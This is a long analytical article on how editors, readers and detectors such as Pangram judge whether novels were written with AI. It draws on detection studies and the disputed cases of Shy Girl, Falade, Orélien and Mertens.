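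Garg has asked when a rewritten text becomes the author's own. Under copyright law, an author who replaced all of a chatbot's sentences would have a good claim to the new ones. But under the Authors Guild's reading of publishing contracts, an author who kept the chatbot's plot could own the words and still have made a false promise about the book.

Tim Requarth, who writes a newsletter, describes the opposite problem by imagining three reporters who use AI in different ways. One does her own research and asks a chatbot to clean up her prose, and a detector would flag her article. The other two would pass, although he thinks AI influenced them more. He adds that many writers would still judge the first reporter most harshly. Russell and colleagues argue that, as AI use spreads, originality will depend less on how a story is written and more on how it is conceived. If so, a detector that looks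 only at wording will often miss what matters most to a story's originality.

A percentage of changed words can't settle Garg's question, because it also matters who changed them. If a humanizer rewords a novel, the author has written no more of it than before, even if the detector's score falls to zero. The book gradually becomes the author's work if the author rewrites it by hand, choosing each sentence and rethinking the scenes, but a detector may give both manuscripts the same score.

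## Can editors, agents and readers tell without software?

Some readers suspected *Shy Girl* from its prose alone, months before anyone published a detector score. Editors at Wildfire and Orbit had much the same prose and went ahead with the book. Nobody at Hachette has said whether the editors missed what those readers saw or noticed it and put it down to the author's style.

### Why readers noticed and two imprints did not act

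According to Dorn, the word "sharp" appears in the novel more than 180 times, which would be about once every 440 words in an 80,000-word book. A man's laughter is "sharp and jagged", a hot shower is "sharp and grounding", and the heroine's shame is "sharp as a knife edge". Her tears are "not despair, not hopelessness" but "something else entirely", a version of the "not X but Y" contrast that many people now associate with chatbots. Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers* (2026) reports that readers also complained that the book lacked depth. The magazine's own review had called it "lackluster".

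Human authors overuse favourite words too, so the repetition doesn't prove that AI wrote the book. If the count comes from Hachette's edition, though, it suggests that nobody edited the prose very closely, because a copy editor who noticed the repetition would normally have cut many of those 180 uses.

Readers also far outnumbered editors. *Shy Girl* collected more than 4,900 ratings on Goodreads, according to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*. Suppose readers and editors each had a 1% chance of suspecting AI. About 49 of 4,900 readers would be suspicious, enough to start a discussion on Reddit, but the chance that at least one of two editors would be suspicious is only about 2%. Readers could therefore have noticed first even if they were no better than editors at detecting AI.

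Dorn attributes the editors' failure partly to the layoffs her anonymous source described. She adds that publishers used to do developmental editing themselves, but agencies now have to submit nearly publishable work. *Shy Girl* had no agent for its British sale, so it skipped the stage where much of that editing now happens.

She also blames genre formulas. Publishers sell romance, horror and fantasy partly through "tropes" (familiar plot elements, such as enemies who become lovers) and "comps" (successful books that a new one resembles). *Shy Girl* belongs to a niche called "femgore", whose forerunners include Rachel Yoder's *Nightbitch*, in which a woman becomes a dog. An editor looking for a book that resembles other books may see a derivative one as a safe purchase.

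The book's sales are probably the best explanation, because they could have influenced both imprints. An editor who would reject an unknown manuscript for its prose may overlook similar prose in a chart-topping novel, concluding that its readers don't mind. Editors in 2025 also had little reason to ask whether such a book came from a chatbot, while people who opened it after seeing the accusations were looking for evidence.

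### A coin toss on Christie and Sayers

An experiment with detective fiction suggests that most people can't spot AI writing even when they are looking for it. For *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing* (2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues cut six books by Agatha Christie and six by Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one, keeping the key details but changing the structure. They then showed 119 people five pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, with 90 seconds per pair to pick the AI one. The participants were right 297 times out of 595, or 49.9%, about what guessing would produce.

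Simple software did far better on the same kind of excerpt. The researchers trained five classifiers that considered only which words an excerpt contained, not their order, and these were right between 93.1% and 98.1% of the time. The best one gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), a later study that uses the same method, gives the starting weight as:

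w = (a − h) / (a + h)

Here a and h are the number of times the word appears in the AI and human training texts, respectively. A word that appears 30 times in AI text and 10 times in human text starts with a weight of 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights, and the classifier labels a text as AI if the total, including a fixed constant, is zero or more.

The classifier weights show what GPT-4.1 had changed. Where Christie or Sayers wrote "said", it often used "remarked" or "responded". It also tended to replace plain words such as "good" and "beautiful" with fancier ones, "door" with "entrance" and "body" with "corpse". Suvanto and colleagues estimate that its word choice was about 22% more varied overall. No single word identified its text, and the best classifier was still right about 88% of the time after the researchers removed 100 of the most common strongly weighted words. A person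 reading at normal speed can't keep track of hundreds of small differences in word choice.

But the experiment is weak evidence of how well an editor could spot a new AI-written novel. At the rate of one "sharp" every 440 words, only about one 100-word excerpt in five would contain the word, and no single excerpt would show that the writer used it habitually. The events and characters in the rewritten excerpts came from Christie and Sayers, so readers couldn't look for the thin plots and lack of depth that people complain about in AI fiction. Modern readers may also struggle to judge what sounds natural in British prose of the 1920s and 1930s.

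The participants weren't a sample of editors either, and few were native English speakers, though all had a good command of the language. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) nevertheless treats the result as proof that people who read closely for a living perform at chance. The test also used only five pairs, and an earlier test with 19 people and ten excerpts produced 55% accuracy. The task was easier than an editor's in one way, because the participants knew that exactly one text in each pair was AI.

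The classifiers' scores don't transfer to new novels either. Their test excerpts came from the same 12 books as their training excerpts, and some of the differences they learned were between older and modern English, which wouldn't help with a thriller written in 2026. The word "exited" appeared 61 times in the AI training excerpts and never in the human ones, because writers seldom used it before about 1960. GPT-4.1 also changed "to-day" to "today" and "mon ami" to "my friend".

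### People who write with AI do much better

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found a group of readers who were very good at recognising AI text. The study used 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by chatbots from the same headlines.

Nine people judged the first 60 articles. Four of them never used chatbots or didn't use them for writing. On average, these four caught 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often used chatbots for writing or editing, and they went on to judge all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, an AI-written article on the search for a ninth planet that they took to be human.

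Individually, they were much less reliable. The table compares their results on all 300 articles with those of two detectors from early 2025.

| Reader or detector | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Reader 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Reader 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| Reader 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% |
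| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% |

Reader 3 did well until the researchers switched to o1-pro, a newer model. This reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both often. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the signs of AI writing that the five readers had listed, Reader 3 missed all 30 of its articles, while the five readers' majority vote was still right about every one.

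The vote worked because the five looked for different things. They mentioned word choice in 53% of their explanations, citing words such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including lists of three and "not only ... but also". They also noted grammar that was too perfect, a lack of originality, and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. Only one noticed the names, although 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude included an Emily or a Sarah.

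Publishers usually have one editor read a manuscript, not five people who vote. Suppose that editor is as good as Reader 4 and receives 1,000 manuscripts, 50 of which contain AI text. The editor would catch about 49 of the 50 but would also wrongly suspect 57 of the other 950, so more than half of the suspected manuscripts would contain no AI text. An editor like Reader 5 would wrongly suspect only about 12.

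The researchers also chose the five for their skill. One had done well in a pilot study, so the researchers recruited and tested ten more people with similar experience. Only four passed. The study therefore shows that some people who write with AI can recognise it very reliably, but not that everyone who uses ChatGPT every day can. The first 60 articles were part of the selection, but the other 240 were a fair test, and the majority vote's only error was among those 240.

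The study provides little evidence about fiction. In the pilot, the one skilled reader caught 97% of the AI stories, and the other four caught 62.5% on average. But the human stories came from a Reddit forum where people type in capitals and shorten "you" to "u", which made them easy to tell from a chatbot's. The researchers left edited fiction for later work.

Malin Hay argued on the *London Review of Books* blog that literary editors may be the worst equipped to recognise AI writing, as Liberal England's *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026) reports. The backgrounds of the nine readers give this some support. Most of the five skilled readers were editors, proofreaders or writers, but so were three of the four who did badly. The two groups differed instead in their use of AI for writing.

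Nine people can't establish that, but other studies point the same way. About 900 people who guessed whether AI or a person had written various texts were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Familiarity with AI seemed to help, while people who claimed a literary background did worse. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* describes a study in which experienced members of an editorial board had trouble telling AI papers from human ones, though those who had used language models did better. Knowing the subject isn't enough either, since urologists judging abstracts in their own field were right 49% of the time in *Confidence without consensus?*

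An editor who refuses to use chatbots may therefore be worse at spotting AI prose. Such an editor could study examples of it instead, but none of these experiments tested whether that works as well as using chatbots.

### What Amazon reviewers base their accusations on

Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied how often readers raise the suspicion that a book is AI-generated without being told, as they are in experiments, that half the texts are AI. The September study covers 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight mostly non-fiction categories. Dibia collected the reviews between 28 February and 7 March 2026, before Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, so news of the withdrawal can't have prompted them.

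A language model scored each review for how strongly it suggested that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked all the flagged ones by hand. The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI, where three titles accounted for all 13 flagged reviews, and under 6% in every other category. Two of the 38 turned out not to mention AI authorship at all. The remaining 36 gave these main grounds:

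| Main ground for the suspicion | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style | 8 |
| No evidence given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Visible AI output and an untraceable author are the strongest grounds for suspecting AI, because other people can check them. Only seven of the 36 reviews cite either. Most of the others amount to a complaint that the book was bad in a way the reviewer associates with AI.

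The study can't show whether the reviewers were right, because Dibia had no independent record of how the books were written. Two reviewers were certainly wrong, because the books they called AI-written were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The 4.4% also can't be used to estimate how common AI text is. Dibia sampled only critical reviews of bestsellers, mainly those that Amazon ranked as most helpful, and readers who don't notice AI text won't mention it in a review.

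A book's subject also appears to affect whether reviewers suspect AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about history, gardening or self-help. Books about AI may really contain more AI text, but their reviewers also already have AI in mind. The same could happen to novelists now that agents and readers expect AI in the submissions pile. They may find a manuscript dull for the same reasons as before, but now attribute the dullness to AI.

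### How good are the usual signs?

The agents Jane Friedman interviewed in 2025 mentioned lists of three and too many adjectives as signs of AI writing. The "not X but Y" contrast has since become just as notorious. Chatbots do overuse these patterns, and skilled readers also cited lists of three. But people used all of them long before chatbots, and a sign is useful only to the extent that it appears more often in AI writing than in human writing.

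StoryScope, a study by Russell and colleagues, found that the narrator explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones, and that 79% of AI stories and 57% of human ones had no subplot. Suppose those rates applied to an agent's submissions, 5% of which contain AI text. A submission whose narrator explains the theme would then have about a 7% chance of containing AI text. If it also had no subplot, the chance would be about 10%, assuming the two signs are independent, so about nine in ten submissions with both signs would still be human work.

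Combining many signs works better, as it did for the word-counting classifiers. In the parliamentary study, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.13% of British motions from 2021 when it classified each one as a whole. It wrongly flagged 2.35%, about 18 times as many, when one suspicious paragraph was enough to flag a motion. An agent who judges a manuscript by one suspicious paragraph risks the same kind of mistake.

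Some of the signs contradict each other. The skilled readers in the 2025 experiment treated flawless grammar as a mark of AI, while some Amazon reviewers treated bad grammar as one. Critics of *Shy Girl* pointed to a repeated word, but GPT-4.1's detective prose had a more varied vocabulary than the originals. Both repetition and variety could be typical of AI. A model rewording a short passage needs new words, whereas one writing a novel scene by scene may reuse the same words in each scene. If so, an editor would need to know how someone used the model to know which sign to look for.

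Avoiding "said" is a more promising sign. It appeared in the detective excerpts, and the skilled readers of news articles similarly noticed that people keep writing "says" while chatbots use "notes" or "explains". But many inexperienced novelists also avoid "said", and they are the people who send manuscripts to agents.

Formulaic polish is an even weaker sign in commercial fiction, where publishers ask for familiar tropes and writers pay editors to smooth their prose. Signs like this may also disappear. Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models, so an agent relying on last year's list would miss some new AI text and still suspect writers who use them. Tidy plots and over-explained themes may last longer because they are harder to edit out. In 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because it’s stupid and bad*, a StoryScope researcher says people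 can now name some of the "underlying traits" of AI fiction. But the StoryScope study tested software, and nobody has shown that an editor with a list of those traits would do as well.

### The manuscripts nobody notices

Several of Friedman's interviewees found AI prose painfully obvious. They were probably right about the examples they had in mind, but they would not have noticed any AI prose that they mistook for human writing, so their experience can't show how often they miss it.

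An agent who correctly spots 20 AI manuscripts in a year can't tell from those how many others went unnoticed. If 200 came in, the agent missed 180, but the year would seem no different from one in which only 20 came in. Either way, every AI manuscript the agent knew about would have looked obvious. Kate Nash's query letter, which still had the prompt in it, is an extreme example.

Agents also rarely find out when they are wrong. A rejected author who used AI has no reason to admit it, and one who didn't may never learn that the agent suspected it. So an agent can grow more confident over the years without becoming more accurate, like the four readers who rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 while guessing.

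Kate McKean said she would probably reject an AI manuscript anyway for being dull. That protects an agency only while the people who choose books find AI writing dull. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment on imitating living authors, readers compared short passages on quality and style without knowing which were AI. Readers with postgraduate training in writing preferred the human passages when the chatbots had worked from prompts alone, but many ordinary readers preferred the AI ones, according to University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). When the researchers trained a model on an author's books, even the expert readers often preferred its writing. An agent choosing on quality could then favour the AI manuscript over a human one.

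An agency could estimate how many AI-written manuscripts its agents miss by comparing their suspicions with an independent check. Suppose the agents suspect 20 manuscripts in a year's submissions, a good detector flags 45, and 18 are on both lists. If both lists are entirely correct, the agents caught 18 of the 45 the detector flagged, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of all the AI-written manuscripts, the total would be about 50, and they would have missed about 30. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

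The estimate assumes that the agents and the detector miss different manuscripts. But both are more likely to catch clumsy AI text than carefully disguised AI text, so the true total would probably be higher than 50. A better test would be to slip some manuscripts known to be by people and some known to be by AI into the pile, and count how many of each the agents suspect.

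## What happened when manuscripts were judged by detectors?

Publishers and agents acted on their suspicions without waiting for a test like that. Between July and November 2026, the novelists Jerry Falade, Thélyson Orélien and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens each lost an agent or a publisher over suspected AI use. All three deny that AI wrote their books, and nobody has independently established the truth in any of the cases.

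| | Falade | Orélien | Mertens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran a detector | Reportedly not his agency | An anonymous account on X | A British publisher, after her agent had tried two other detectors |
| Reported result | None | "Almost entirely" AI, according to Pangram | Pangram indicated AI text; the two others passed it |
| Other evidence | His account changed, according to the agency | Traces of AI in the novel's files | 11 drafts and a notebook |
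| Author's reply | Used AI only for research | Wrote the book himself | Used only grammar, punctuation and formatting tools |
| Who decided | His agency | His Quebec publisher | Her agent |
| What followed | A deal worth at least $2 million ended | No reprint; a German publisher also cancelled | The agent dropped her and began cancelling deals |

### Falade's agents could not confirm how he wrote his novel

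Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. Minotaur Books, an imprint of Macmillan, won a 14-way auction for his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. SmarterArticles puts the price at $2.4 million for two books, while Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) notes reports ranging from $2 million to $4 million. Minotaur planned to publish the novel in 2028, according to People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

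Falade's agents at Europa Content withdrew the book on 29 July, while they were still selling other rights. An editor had accused him of using AI to write parts of the novel, according to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). Arts Lounge NYC's *Artificial Intelligence Allegations a Modern Gatekeeping* (2026) adds that an editor suggested using detection software during a meeting, but Marc Gerald, the agent who had championed the book, did not support the idea. The agency reportedly ran no detector, and it has not publicly said what evidence it had.

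The agents told publishers by email that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", but they did not accuse Falade of using AI. They had vetted the book with him during the submission process and had trusted his assurance that he hadn't used AI "as a resource in the writing or editorial process". They said parts of his account changed in a further conversation, after which they could no longer support that assurance.

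Falade says that nobody asked him about AI and that he never agreed to let anyone run his book through a detector. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had used AI for research but not to write the novel. To support this, he cites time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. Falade, who is Black, also believes his race contributed to the scrutiny. He has hired a lawyer and says he will keep trying to publish the novel.

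He and the agency contradict each other about whether it asked him. An email or a note of the conversation might settle that without detection software.

The dispute over his changing account may be smaller than it sounds. If Falade first said he hadn't used AI and later mentioned the research, the agents could fairly say his account had changed, even if he wrote every word himself. The agency hasn't said whether this happened. Other agents might not have objected to the research. McKean, for example, doesn't count using a chatbot like a search engine as writing a book with AI.

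Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents, rather than the publisher, withdrew the book. At 15%, their commission on $2 million would have been $300,000, so they probably had serious doubts. But Europa Content also has to sell its next book to many of the same 14 bidders, so it had a business reason to withdraw the novel even if it thought Falade was probably telling the truth.

Copyright added to the risk. Film Stories' *The book deal* reports that the agency was also offering the novel as a film project, and a studio, like a publisher, wants to know it can own what it pays for. As far as anyone has reported, Falade's agents gave up a very valuable book because of what he told them, or what they believed he had told them, so his case has little to do with whether detectors work.

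### Orélien's publisher found traces of AI in his files

In Orélien's case, the first accusation relied on a detector, but his publisher acted on different evidence. Orélien is a Haitian-born Quebec writer. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), won a prize from the French retailer Fnac and was in the running for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award. Les Éditions du Boréal published it in Quebec and Grasset in France.

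In September, an anonymous X account called Balance ton Claude wrote that "according to Pangram" AI had written almost the entire novel. Somers and Hershberger (2026) report in the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch that Orélien and Grasset denied it. Rights to the book had sold in 20 countries.

Nobody can properly check this accusation without the file the account uploaded, the version of Pangram it used and the full results. The novel is also in French, while the strongest evidence for Pangram's accuracy comes from English text. Its error rate on French fiction may be similar, but tests on English novels can't establish that.

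The newspaper La Presse then found that Orélien had plagiarised other writers in work published between 2012 and 2014. In October he admitted this and called it "unacceptable", but he continued to deny using AI. The Goncourt jury removed the novel from consideration. *Allégations d'IA* (Glorieux, 2026) attributes that decision to both the AI allegations and the plagiarism, so the jury did not simply accept a detector's result. Plagiarism from ten years before chatbots is poor evidence that AI wrote a later novel, although it gave people a reason not to rely on Orélien's word.

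In September Boréal announced that it was helping him gather evidence of how he had written the book. By 17 October he had decided to stop. Boréal told La Presse Canadienne that it respected his decision but would have preferred to give definitive answers. It kept the novel on sale and planned a new printing for the following week, even though it said sales had slowed.

Boréal dropped Orélien four days later. La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) quotes the publisher's statement that new evidence, confirmed in the previous few days, indicated the use of AI in the writing process. Orélien had repeatedly assured Boréal that he had never used AI for the novel. Boréal said it would not reprint the book or publish anything else by him.

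The new evidence came from metadata, the information that software stores in a file alongside the text, such as the file's creation date. *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (Fabris, 2026) reports that Boréal relied on traces of AI in the metadata of the novel's files. Friedman describes the evidence as coming from early versions of the manuscript. *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that an outside analysis found the traces in some of the files. Boréal could not establish exactly how Orélien had used AI and said there might never be a definitive answer.

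Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*, also says that the traces don't show what the AI did. In principle, a trace might come from a chatbot that wrote a chapter or one that only corrected the spelling. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to examine the files and the analysis.

Orélien's denials also differ in how much they rule out. Boréal says he told it that he had never used AI to create the book. In public, he had said that AI created "no sentence" of the novel. After Boréal dropped him, he repeated that he had written the book himself, according to RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026). Someone who used a chatbot only for suggestions or corrections could honestly make both public statements, so genuine traces of AI use would damage his assurance to Boréal more than his public claims.

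The metadata makes it more likely that AI had some part in the novel. But the X account had claimed that AI wrote nearly all of it, and traces in a few files can't confirm a share that large.

In mid-November, Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reported that the German publisher Rowohlt had cancelled its spring 2027 edition because of undisclosed AI use. Unless Rowohlt carried out its own investigation, its decision adds no evidence about how Orélien wrote the book.

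### Mertens showed her drafts, but the scan counted for more

Of the three books, only Mertens's *Wild Horse Country* lost its agent because of a publisher's own scan. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, explained what had happened in a letter to colleagues. The entertainment reporter Jeff Sneider published the letter in his newsletter, and Kathleen Schmidt reposted it on Substack.

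O'Keefe had taken more precautions than most agents describe taking. Before signing Mertens, she asked Mertens whether she had used AI, and Mertens said she had not. The agency's contract also prohibited AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe then ran portions of the novel through detectors from Grammarly and Winston, and both rated them as human-written.

One morning in November, a British publisher contacted her with concerns after running the novel through Pangram Pro, which indicated AI-generated text. Friedman writes that the publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK. O'Keefe wrote to colleagues the same day that she could no longer represent the book and would cancel every deal already agreed. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) lists a two-book deal with Ullstein in Germany and offers from the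 Netherlands and Italy. One of Sneider's sources said the American rights had been about to sell for "a ton" of money.

Mertens had given O'Keefe 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She told O'Keefe that she had used Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools, but no language model to construct her prose. In a later statement, covered in The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, Mertens again denied using AI and cited her drafts, handwritten notes and research. According to Entangled Text, she is taking legal advice.

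Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the book when two other detectors had not. The detectors may have checked different text, since O'Keefe tested only portions and the publisher may have scanned the whole manuscript. Detectors can also disagree about the same page, and Pangram has done better than most in independent tests. The two passes therefore shouldn't outweigh Pangram's flag just because there are more of them, though the results don't show that Pangram was right.

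O'Keefe wrote that the scan indicated "AI generation in the text", but she did not say what percentage was flagged or in which chapters, the details that would help most. Her phrase "a very concerning result" could describe flags across most of the novel, which would be strong evidence of AI wording, or one flagged page, which would prove very little.

It also matters which Grammarly features Mertens used, because Grammarly can rewrite text as well as correct it. Corrections had the least effect in Pangram's own tests, so they are unlikely to explain a high score across a whole book, but rewriting might. O'Keefe wrote that the Pangram result contradicted Mertens's account, which would be true if the score was high but not necessarily if it was low.

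O'Keefe also says in the letter that she cannot represent work that is AI "generated or enhanced". That would rule out even a human-written novel polished with AI, so we can't tell from her decision whether she thought AI had written the book.

According to Friedman, many writers were outraged that a score had counted for more than the author's notes and drafts. Some agents were angry with O'Keefe for not defending her client. Drafts can't rule out AI help during revision, but they could have shown when each flagged passage first appeared and how it changed. The letter doesn't mention anyone checking this.

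### Dropping a book without deciding who wrote it

We can't judge how accurate detectors are from these cases, because people dispute the origin of the text. Pangram made a mistake if Mertens wrote every word and may have been right if she didn't, but O'Keefe would have sent the same letter either way.

The three dropped authors can't be counted as three successful detections by Pangram, because no one has reported a detector result for Falade's book. Mertens isn't a proven false positive either, since the only evidence for that so far is her own. The three cases also became public because they involved large deals or a famous prize, so even if we knew the truth about all of them, they wouldn't be a fair sample of the manuscripts that publishers scan.

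They do show how little certainty a publisher or agent needs before dropping a book. Suppose a publisher expects to earn a profit G if a novel is genuine, and to lose L if AI use comes to light. If p is the chance that the book contains AI text, and any AI text would eventually be exposed, publishing is worthwhile only if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L)

If a publisher would earn $300,000 from a human-written book but lose $700,000 on one containing AI text, it would lose money on average by publishing any book with more than a 30% chance of containing AI text. It could therefore drop a novel that it believed was 65% likely to be entirely human. These figures are invented, but a publisher could reject a book it thinks is probably human whenever a scandal would cost much more than the book would earn.

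The author's loss doesn't appear in the formula. If the publisher had to pay the author C in compensation for dropping the book, the limit would rise to (G + C) / (G + L). Compensation of $200,000 would raise it from 30% to 50% and give the publisher more reason to investigate before deciding. Agents face a similar imbalance, since defending one client risks their reputation with every editor they deal with.

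Falade's agents withdrew his book on the day of the meeting at which they say his account changed. O'Keefe acted in less than a day. Boréal took about a month, during which it helped Orélien look for evidence and obtained the outside analysis. It still couldn't say exactly what he had done, but it based its decision on more than a detector score.

The agents had less room to wait because they were still offering the books to buyers, whom they could have misled by continuing to sell a manuscript they doubted. But they could have paused the sales without dropping the author. O'Keefe suspended all deals in her letter, which would have protected the buyers while somebody compared the scan with the 11 drafts. In the same letter, however, she announced that she was cancelling the deals and ending her representation of the author.

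A court might eventually provide a firmer answer, since each side could demand the other's files and messages. Friedman wrote on 27 November, many months after the first accusations, that nobody seemed to be suing. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and an author who sued would have to hand over private working material. Some writers may have avoided court because they had something to hide, but an innocent author with little money would also have good reasons to avoid it.

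### How practice changed after March

In March, the Big Five editor who described using detectors would speak only anonymously. The next public statement by a large publisher came in June at the US Book Show, where an interviewer asked chief executives how they were dealing with AI-generated manuscripts. Without mentioning *Shy Girl*, David Shelley of Hachette Book Group said that the company had no systematic way to check for AI authorship and that detection programs were largely imperfect (Hershberger, 2026, *US Book Show Sessions on AI, Growth*).

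Hachette had therefore still not introduced a routine check almost three months after withdrawing the novel. Shelley was right that detectors are imperfect, but that is a better reason not to treat a flag as proof than not to scan. A detector could still be useful if editors had to investigate every flag before deciding anything.

Penguin Random House has said openly that it uses AI detection, according to Friedman. She doesn't specify whether it scans every submission or only those an editor doubts, or what happens after a high score. The Mertens case suggests that at least one of its British divisions scans some novels before buying them, if the reports about Cornerstone are correct.

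Smaller publishers have been more specific. Brooke Warner, who runs She Writes Press, asks authors on its submission form whether they used AI. In *Book Publishing Doesn’t Know What It Thinks About AI*, she explains that some ignore the question or lie, so she runs suspicious submissions through Pangram. She considers a machine to be the co-writer of a manuscript that is 30% AI-generated. She also recognises that authors have a reason to lie, since a publisher will probably reject them if they admit using AI.

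Warner has checked her own writing with Pangram about seven times without a false positive. That is far too few tests to measure an error rate, and they are all of one person's prose. But they give her some idea of how the software handles writing she knows is human, which an editor who scans only other people's manuscripts wouldn't have.

A survey of academic authors suggests that Warner is right not to rely on disclosure. Somers and Hershberger's newsletter reports that, according to Oxford University Press, about 46% of scholars who had published a book in the previous year used AI in preparing it. Only 8% of the authors had used it and fully disclosed this. Much of the use was for editing, references or translation, and scholars may behave differently from novelists. Still, a publisher that relied on disclosure would miss a lot of AI use.

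Agents have been slower than publishers to adopt detectors. McKean said on 1 December that agents almost never scan submissions, and that until about an hour before writing her post she had thought Pangram was called "PanAgram". She did mention a writer who said on Instagram that an agent had requested their full manuscript, run it through Pangram and rejected it because of the result.

O'Keefe's checks don't necessarily contradict McKean. McKean was mainly discussing manuscripts from strangers, which an agent can reject without giving a reason. O'Keefe wanted reassurance about an author she represented, whose book she intended to sell around the world. An agent who has no use for a detector when reading query letters may still have good reason to use one before sending a novel to publishers.

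McKean wouldn't use a detector even then. If she suspected an existing client, she would reread the book and then talk to the author. This is kinder to the author and avoids risking a false flag. But if the publisher then scans the book, she could be in O'Keefe's position, answering questions about a result she has never seen when foreign deals have already been agreed.

Scanning a manuscript without permission can also cause disputes. Falade objected that he had never consented to a scan, and McKean tells writers they can add a line to their manuscripts refusing permission for one. She expects the line mainly to protect the author if somebody scans the book anyway. A publisher that wants to screen submissions could avoid such disputes by saying so in its guidelines, naming the software and explaining what happens to the file.

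The mismatch between O'Keefe's detectors and the publisher's also supports Farber's call for agents to act together. Agents and publishers could agree on which software to use, how much of a book to test and how an author may respond if a book is flagged. Without this, a manuscript can pass the agent's check and fail the publisher's a few weeks later, when an accusation will do the author far more damage.

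### Would earlier screening end the scandals?

In *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End*, Friedman (2026) expects most public disputes of this kind to stop fairly soon. She argues that the disputed books came from a period when few trade publishers looked for AI use and few authors knew that anyone could detect it. Until 2026, she had heard no consumer publishers or agents say they used software like Pangram. Now they know that any reader can scan a published book and post the result. A sensible publisher will want to know the score first, and so will an agent who doesn't want an editor to discover it.

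She rejects the idea that publishers can rely on trust when they handle many books or don't know the authors. She accepts that Pangram makes mistakes but thinks it is right often enough to be useful. In her experience, its critics usually rely on other detectors, the free version of Pangram, or passages of no more than a couple of thousand words.

The evidence supports her on length, since a whole novel gives a detector far more text to analyze than a page. She also suggests that an editor respond to a detector's result by telling the author that AI seems to have been involved and asking how they used it. That would let the author explain before anybody makes a decision, although a dishonest author could use the opportunity to invent a better story.

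Her explanation fits *Shy Girl* and Orélien's novel, which were already in bookshops when readers started posting Pangram scores. It fits the other two cases less well. Falade's book was still two years from publication, and no detector score set off the dispute.

The Mertens case is the more serious problem for her prediction. The case became public less than a month after her prediction, and the scandal began with the kind of check she expects to prevent scandals. The British publisher scanned the novel before publishing it, but other publishers had already agreed deals. If O'Keefe had used Pangram before sending the book out, there would have been no deals to cancel and probably no news story. Screening may therefore prevent public scandals only if the agent does it before the first sale, with a detector at least as good as the publishers'.

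Some disputes could also continue even if everyone screened new manuscripts. Publishers have released thousands of books that nobody scanned, and anyone with an anonymous account can test them. An author may also disguise AI text well enough to pass today's detector, and a reader with a better one may find it after publication. Publishers can reduce that risk, but not eliminate it, by scanning again shortly before printing.

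Scandals could also become rarer without detectors making fewer mistakes. The writer on Instagram only knew that Pangram had led to the rejection because the agent said so. If agents and publishers scan manuscripts early and keep the results to themselves, an author whose work the software misjudges will receive an ordinary rejection and won't know there is a result to dispute.

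## What can publishers use besides detectors?

The easiest way to learn how an author wrote a book is to ask. How far a publisher can trust the answer depends on what the author would lose by telling the truth.

### Asking the author

Some agents ask about AI on their submission forms. Jane Friedman gives a typical question: "Was any part of this book or query package created by AI?" Writers asked Friedman whether they had to say yes if they had used a chatbot only for brainstorming, research, outlining or editing. The agent Vicky Weber objects only to text a model generated, so writers could answer no on her form for most of those uses. But they can't know whether another agent applies the same rule.

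Weber's form blocks anyone who answers yes, but the writer can resubmit with a different answer. Writers who truthfully answer yes are therefore certain to be rejected, and they would face no penalty for lying unless someone found out.

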